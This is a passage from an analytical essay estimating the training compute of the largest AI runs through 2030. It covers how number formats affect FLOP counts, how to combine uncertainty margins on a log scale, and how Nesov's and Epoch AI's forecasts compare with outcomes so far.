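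The advantage of FP4 over FP8 is then small, at about 1.15x (1.44 ÷ 1.25) on the GB200. On the GB300 it is about 1.4x because that chip has extra FP4 circuits. If the loss penalty were 60%, the top of its likely range, a GB200 run would do better in FP8.

Rubin's advantage over the GB300 also shrinks, from 1.6 times as many NVFP4 FLOP per gigawatt in the table, which assumes 35% utilization, to about 1.2 times. Better software for Rubin will probably widen its lead, as it did for Blackwell.

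These totals treat the whole run as pretraining. Suppose half of the FLOP went to RL, at an overall utilization of 20% because generating text keeps the chips less busy. Utilization over the whole run would fall from 35% to about 25%, and the GB200 total in FP8 would fall from 7.8e27 to 5.7e27 FLOP.

### Why errors multiply

Training FLOP is a product, so if utilization turns out to be 1.3 times the assumed value, the total is 1.3 times as high too. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each input could be off by the following factors in either direction:

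- utilization: 1.3x
- length of the run: 1.5x
- share of the site: 1.6x
- number format: 2x

Multiplying the four margins gives 6.2x, but this range is much too wide because it assumes every guess is wrong by its full margin in the same direction. If each margin marks a 90% interval, each input has a 5% chance of lying above its range, and the chance that four independent inputs all do is about 6 in a million.

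Logarithms make it easier to combine the errors, because they turn the product into a sum:

**ln(FLOP) = ln(chips) + ln(peak) + ln(utilization) + ln(seconds)**

When independent quantities are added, their variances (the squares of their spreads) add too. So the forecaster takes the logarithm of each margin, squares it, adds the squares, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a factor:

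**combined margin = e^√((ln a)² + (ln b)² + (ln c)² + …)**

| Input | Margin | Logarithm | Square | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 1.3x | 0.26 | 0.07 | 7% |
| Length of the run | 1.5x | 0.41 | 0.16 | 18% |
| Share of the site | 1.6x | 0.47 | 0.22 | 24% |
| Number format | 2x | 0.69 | 0.48 | 51% |
| Combined | 2.6x | 0.97 | 0.93 | 100% |

The combined margin is 2.6x, so a central estimate of 2e27 FLOP would have a 90% interval from about 8e26 to 5e27.

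The number format matters most here because squaring the errors gives extra weight to the largest. Learning the format would narrow the margin from 2.6x to 2.0x, while learning the utilization exactly would narrow it only to 2.5x. A forecaster's time is therefore better spent on the most uncertain input, even if another is easier to research.

Restating the estimate in BF16-equivalent FLOP would remove the format error, but a regulator who applies a raw threshold still needs the format.

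The method assumes that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve. This assumption poorly fits the number format, which can take only a few values, so the 2.6x is approximate.

### When the errors are related

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If two inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction, the sum of squares needs an extra term, 2 × ρ × ln(a) × ln(b), where ρ is the correlation between their errors and runs from −1 to 1. If all four errors always moved together, the margin would be the full 6.2x.

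Format and utilization are probably negatively correlated. A run that turns out to use FP4 has a higher peak than the forecaster assumed but a lower utilization. With a correlation of −0.5, the margin falls from 2.6x to 2.4x.

The length of the run and its share of the site could be positively or negatively correlated. A company determined to build the largest model might give the run more chips and more time, and a correlation of 0.5 would widen the margin to 2.9x. But a company with a fixed budget of chip-hours would have to shorten the run if it used more chips.

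Correlated errors do the most harm in a series of forecasts. A forecaster who assumes that one run uses too large a share of a company's chips will probably make the same mistake for every company and every year. Averaging the forecasts won't remove that error.

### A range for the largest runs of 2027

In the example, the forecaster knows to within 1.6x what share of the site a run uses, which is much too optimistic. A BF16 run of 1e26 FLOP takes under 3% of a gigawatt on GB200s, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP. Before Anthropic disclosed this, Nesov assumed that one run in 2027 would take a whole gigawatt.

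A central guess that the largest run uses 20% of the site, with a margin of 4x either way, gives a range of 5% to 80%. At 35% utilization, 20% of the gigawatt of GB200s delivers 1.6e27 FLOP in FP8. With the other margins unchanged, the combined margin is 5.1x, so the 90% interval is 3e26 to 8e27 FLOP. The share of the site now accounts for 73% of the squared error and the number format for 18%.

These figures imply about a two in three chance that the largest run on such a site exceeds 1e27 FLOP, and about a 3% chance that it exceeds 1e28. The 3% figure is less reliable because it depends on the far end of the bell curve. A developer could also use a larger site or train for six months, so the real chances for late 2027 may be higher.

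A margin of 5x seems reasonable even though the calculation's hardware figures are mostly public. Nesov's estimate for Opus 4.x fell by a factor of four after a single disclosure. His estimate for Anthropic's largest models of 2026 fell by slightly more, from 1.3e27 FLOP in FP8 to an assumed 3e26 in BF16.

### Published forecasts for 2027 and later

Nesov has published several forecasts since late 2024, and they are hard to compare because he changed the number format along the way. The table restates them in BF16-equivalent FLOP, using the chips he assumed:

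| Date of forecast | Run | As published | BF16-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Systems built in 2026–2027 | 5e28 BF16 | 5e28 |
| About May 2025 | 2028 | 5e28 BF16 | 5e28 |
| October 2025 | 2028, 2 GW of Rubin | 8e28 FP4 | 9e27 |
| 2026 | 2027, 1 GW of Blackwell | 6e27 FP8 | 3e27 |
| 2026 | 2028, 3 GW of Blackwell | 2e28 FP8 | 1e28 |
| 2026 | 2029, 5 GW of Rubin | 8e28 FP8 | 1.8e28 |
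| 2026 | 2031, 11 GW of Rubin's successor | 2.2e29 FP8 | unknown |
| December 2026 | Anthropic's next model, 2027 | 1.5e27 BF16 | 1.5e27 |

The October 2025 forecast involves less than a fifth as much BF16-equivalent computation as the one from May, although it looks larger. Nesov assumed 30% utilization over four months. At the 15–18% utilization that tests of Rubin imply, the same machines would deliver 4e28 to 5e28 FLOP in FP4. After the loss penalty, that is equivalent to 3e28 to 4e28 FLOP in a wider format.

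A 5e28 FLOP training run in BF16 now looks infeasible for 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* forecast one by extending the growth in spending and in speed per dollar, which gave a $140 billion system running at 1.5e22 FLOP/s. *What o3 Becomes by 2028* estimated that a system of about that cost would need 5 gigawatts. At Rubin's actual BF16 speed, 1.5e22 FLOP/s takes nearly 12 gigawatts. The earlier forecasts assumed gains in BF16 speed per watt that Rubin didn't achieve.

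The 2026 forecasts each assume that one pretraining run uses 25–33% of a company's computing capacity for three months at 40% utilization. That is 3 of 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 11 of 40 in 2031. The company totals seem plausible. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. The share used for one run is much less certain, and an error in it would affect the forecast for every year.

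Larger training runs will also be short of text. Nesov assumes that about 200 trillion unique tokens are available, but his 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion. He splits the shortfall between repeating the data about twice and making the model about twice as large. Compared with his 2026 model, the 2028 run has 15 times the FLOP. A sparser design, in which each token uses a smaller fraction of the parameters, would double the value of those FLOP, but the data shortage would cancel part of that, so he puts the overall gain at about 20x.

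Nesov's latest revision covers the run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. In his reply to backslashN, he guesses that this will be the company's first model larger than Fable, at about 1.5e27 FLOP in BF16, five times his figure for Fable 5.0. He had expected 6e27 in FP8. The change of format accounts for a factor of two in this fourfold cut, and the rest is a reduction in hardware, to the equivalent of about half a gigawatt on his assumptions.

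The reply doesn't revise the forecasts for later years. Halving the hardware in those forecasts as well would give FP8 totals of about 1e28 for 2028 and 1.1e29 for 2031. These totals seem closer to his current view than the published numbers, although other companies may give their largest runs a bigger share than Anthropic does.

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that growth in compute for the largest training run will fall after about 2028 from 3.55x a year to about 1.4x, the rate at which computation per dollar improves. Spending on a single system can't keep rising, since at the current pace it would reach $770 billion by 2030. In this forecast, compute for the largest run grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes another 22 years.

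A commenter mostly agreed with Nesov that growth would slow but thought this forecast too pessimistic. The commenter estimated that increased chip production and better hardware would bring growth of 1.56x a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17, and also expected chip makers' profit margins to shrink. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would save less than three years.

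### How earlier forecasts turned out

Hardware forecasts have done well. Around May 2025, Nesov expected the Abilene site to hold 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell packages in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.0 million H100-equivalents there in late 2026 corresponds to 400,000 packages. He also expected Rubin to be about twice as fast as Blackwell per rack in BF16, and the actual gain was 1.6x. In FP8, Nvidia had announced a gain of 3.3x and delivered 3.5x.

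The dates were less accurate. *What o3 Becomes by 2028* forecast training systems of about 1 gigawatt by the end of 2025, but the largest single site reached that size in late 2026. At Epoch AI's doubling time of seven months, the largest site would have been roughly 350 megawatts at the end of 2025, though Nesov allowed for systems spread over several sites.

Forecasts of what developers would do with the hardware have been less accurate. In December 2024, Nesov expected 1-gigawatt systems to begin producing models of 5e27 FLOP in 2026. He multiplied the 8e25 FLOP of the models then in use by four factors: 3 for the move from 30,000 to 100,000 H100s, 5 for the next increase in chip numbers, 2.5 for faster chips and 1.5 for longer runs. Together these multiply compute by about 56, which gives about 4.5e27 FLOP.

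No developer has reported a run of that size. Nesov himself assumes a total for Fable 5.0 about 17 times smaller than 5e27 in the same format. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute needed to train Claude. OpenAI, Google and xAI haven't published totals, so one of them could have trained something much larger. But the forecast probably failed, because any such run would have taken up most of the largest sites for months.

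The *Slowdown After 2028* figure of 4e27 FLOP for Abilene has held up better because it was an estimate of the site's capacity. At 824 megawatts, the site could deliver 3.2e27 FLOP in BF16 under the assumptions of the gigawatt example. A capacity forecast gives an upper limit on a run, and the most common mistake has been to treat that limit as a prediction of the run's size.

Nearly all of Nesov's errors about run size have been overestimates. The 2.6x and 5x margins cover only random error around a central estimate, so the central estimate itself has to be lowered. The 2027 estimate therefore assumes a run uses 20% of the site, instead of the 25–33% in Nesov's series.

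Anyone who used the compute forecasts to predict progress would have made the opposite error. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

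If each fivefold increase in compute lowered the loss by a fixed amount, compute would have to grow roughly 80,000x a year instead of 5x to produce the steeper fall, so better algorithms and data probably explain most of it. But OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so training on more code could also have made the fall look steeper than it would on ordinary text.

### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

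In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. It examined four constraints: electricity, chip production, data, and delays in sending signals between chips. It concluded that electricity would probably limit training first, followed by chip production. It did not specify a number format.

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI study commissioned by Google DeepMind, gave the next projection, which was higher. It expected the largest runs to use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time. The largest known run was then Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP, which implies about 5e29 FLOP. The study extrapolates growth of 4–5x a year and argues that investors, regulators, shortages of chips or power, or the automation of AI research could change the trend.

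The study's figures suggest that the trend can't last until 2030. The study estimates that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was running, and that this capacity grows 2.3x a year. If runs stay the same length and their compute grows 4.5x a year, a single run would use about 70% of the world's capacity after five years. That is a larger share than the five best-resourced developers together probably used at the end of 2025.

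Longer runs would ease the problem for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training compute has grown 4.8x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. The compute that frontier clusters could deliver in a one-year run has grown only 3.2x a year, and longer training explains the difference. The two trends meet around March 2029, with an interval from February 2028 to November 2030. After that, staying on the 4.8x trend would require runs longer than a year. Growth would then probably drop to about 3.2x, and it could drop earlier, because few developers would want to train a single model for a whole year.

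The lower projection of 2e29 is more plausible. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 3x a year from Grok 4 in July 2025. Chip supply is keeping up so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of its research, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

We can check the projection of 2e29 FLOP against the gigawatt example. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, expect the largest single training runs in 2030 to draw 4–16 gigawatts. If Rubin were still the best chip, a 100-day run at 16 gigawatts would deliver about 2.6e29 FLOP in NVFP4 at the estimated speed, but only about 6e28 in BF16, which is short of the projection. A 100-day run at 4 gigawatts would deliver about 6e28 in NVFP4. A run could therefore reach 2e29 with a very large site and four-bit training, or with better chips or more time.

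Moving data between chips may also limit training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that it limits scaling beyond about 2e28 FLOP, the size Nesov forecast for 2028 before his latest revision. Developers might raise this limit by processing much more text in each training step, so that the chips exchange data less often. Signal delays impose an absolute limit only at about 2e31 FLOP, 100 times the 2030 projection.

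Nesov's figure for 2030 is 1e29 FLOP in FP8, within a factor of two of Epoch AI's 2e29. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nesov estimated how much power AI companies would have and what share one run would get, while Epoch AI estimated what would be technically possible. If developers continue to use most of their compute for experiments and serving customers, as Anthropic appears to do, runs in 2030 could be far below both figures even if there is enough hardware to reach them.
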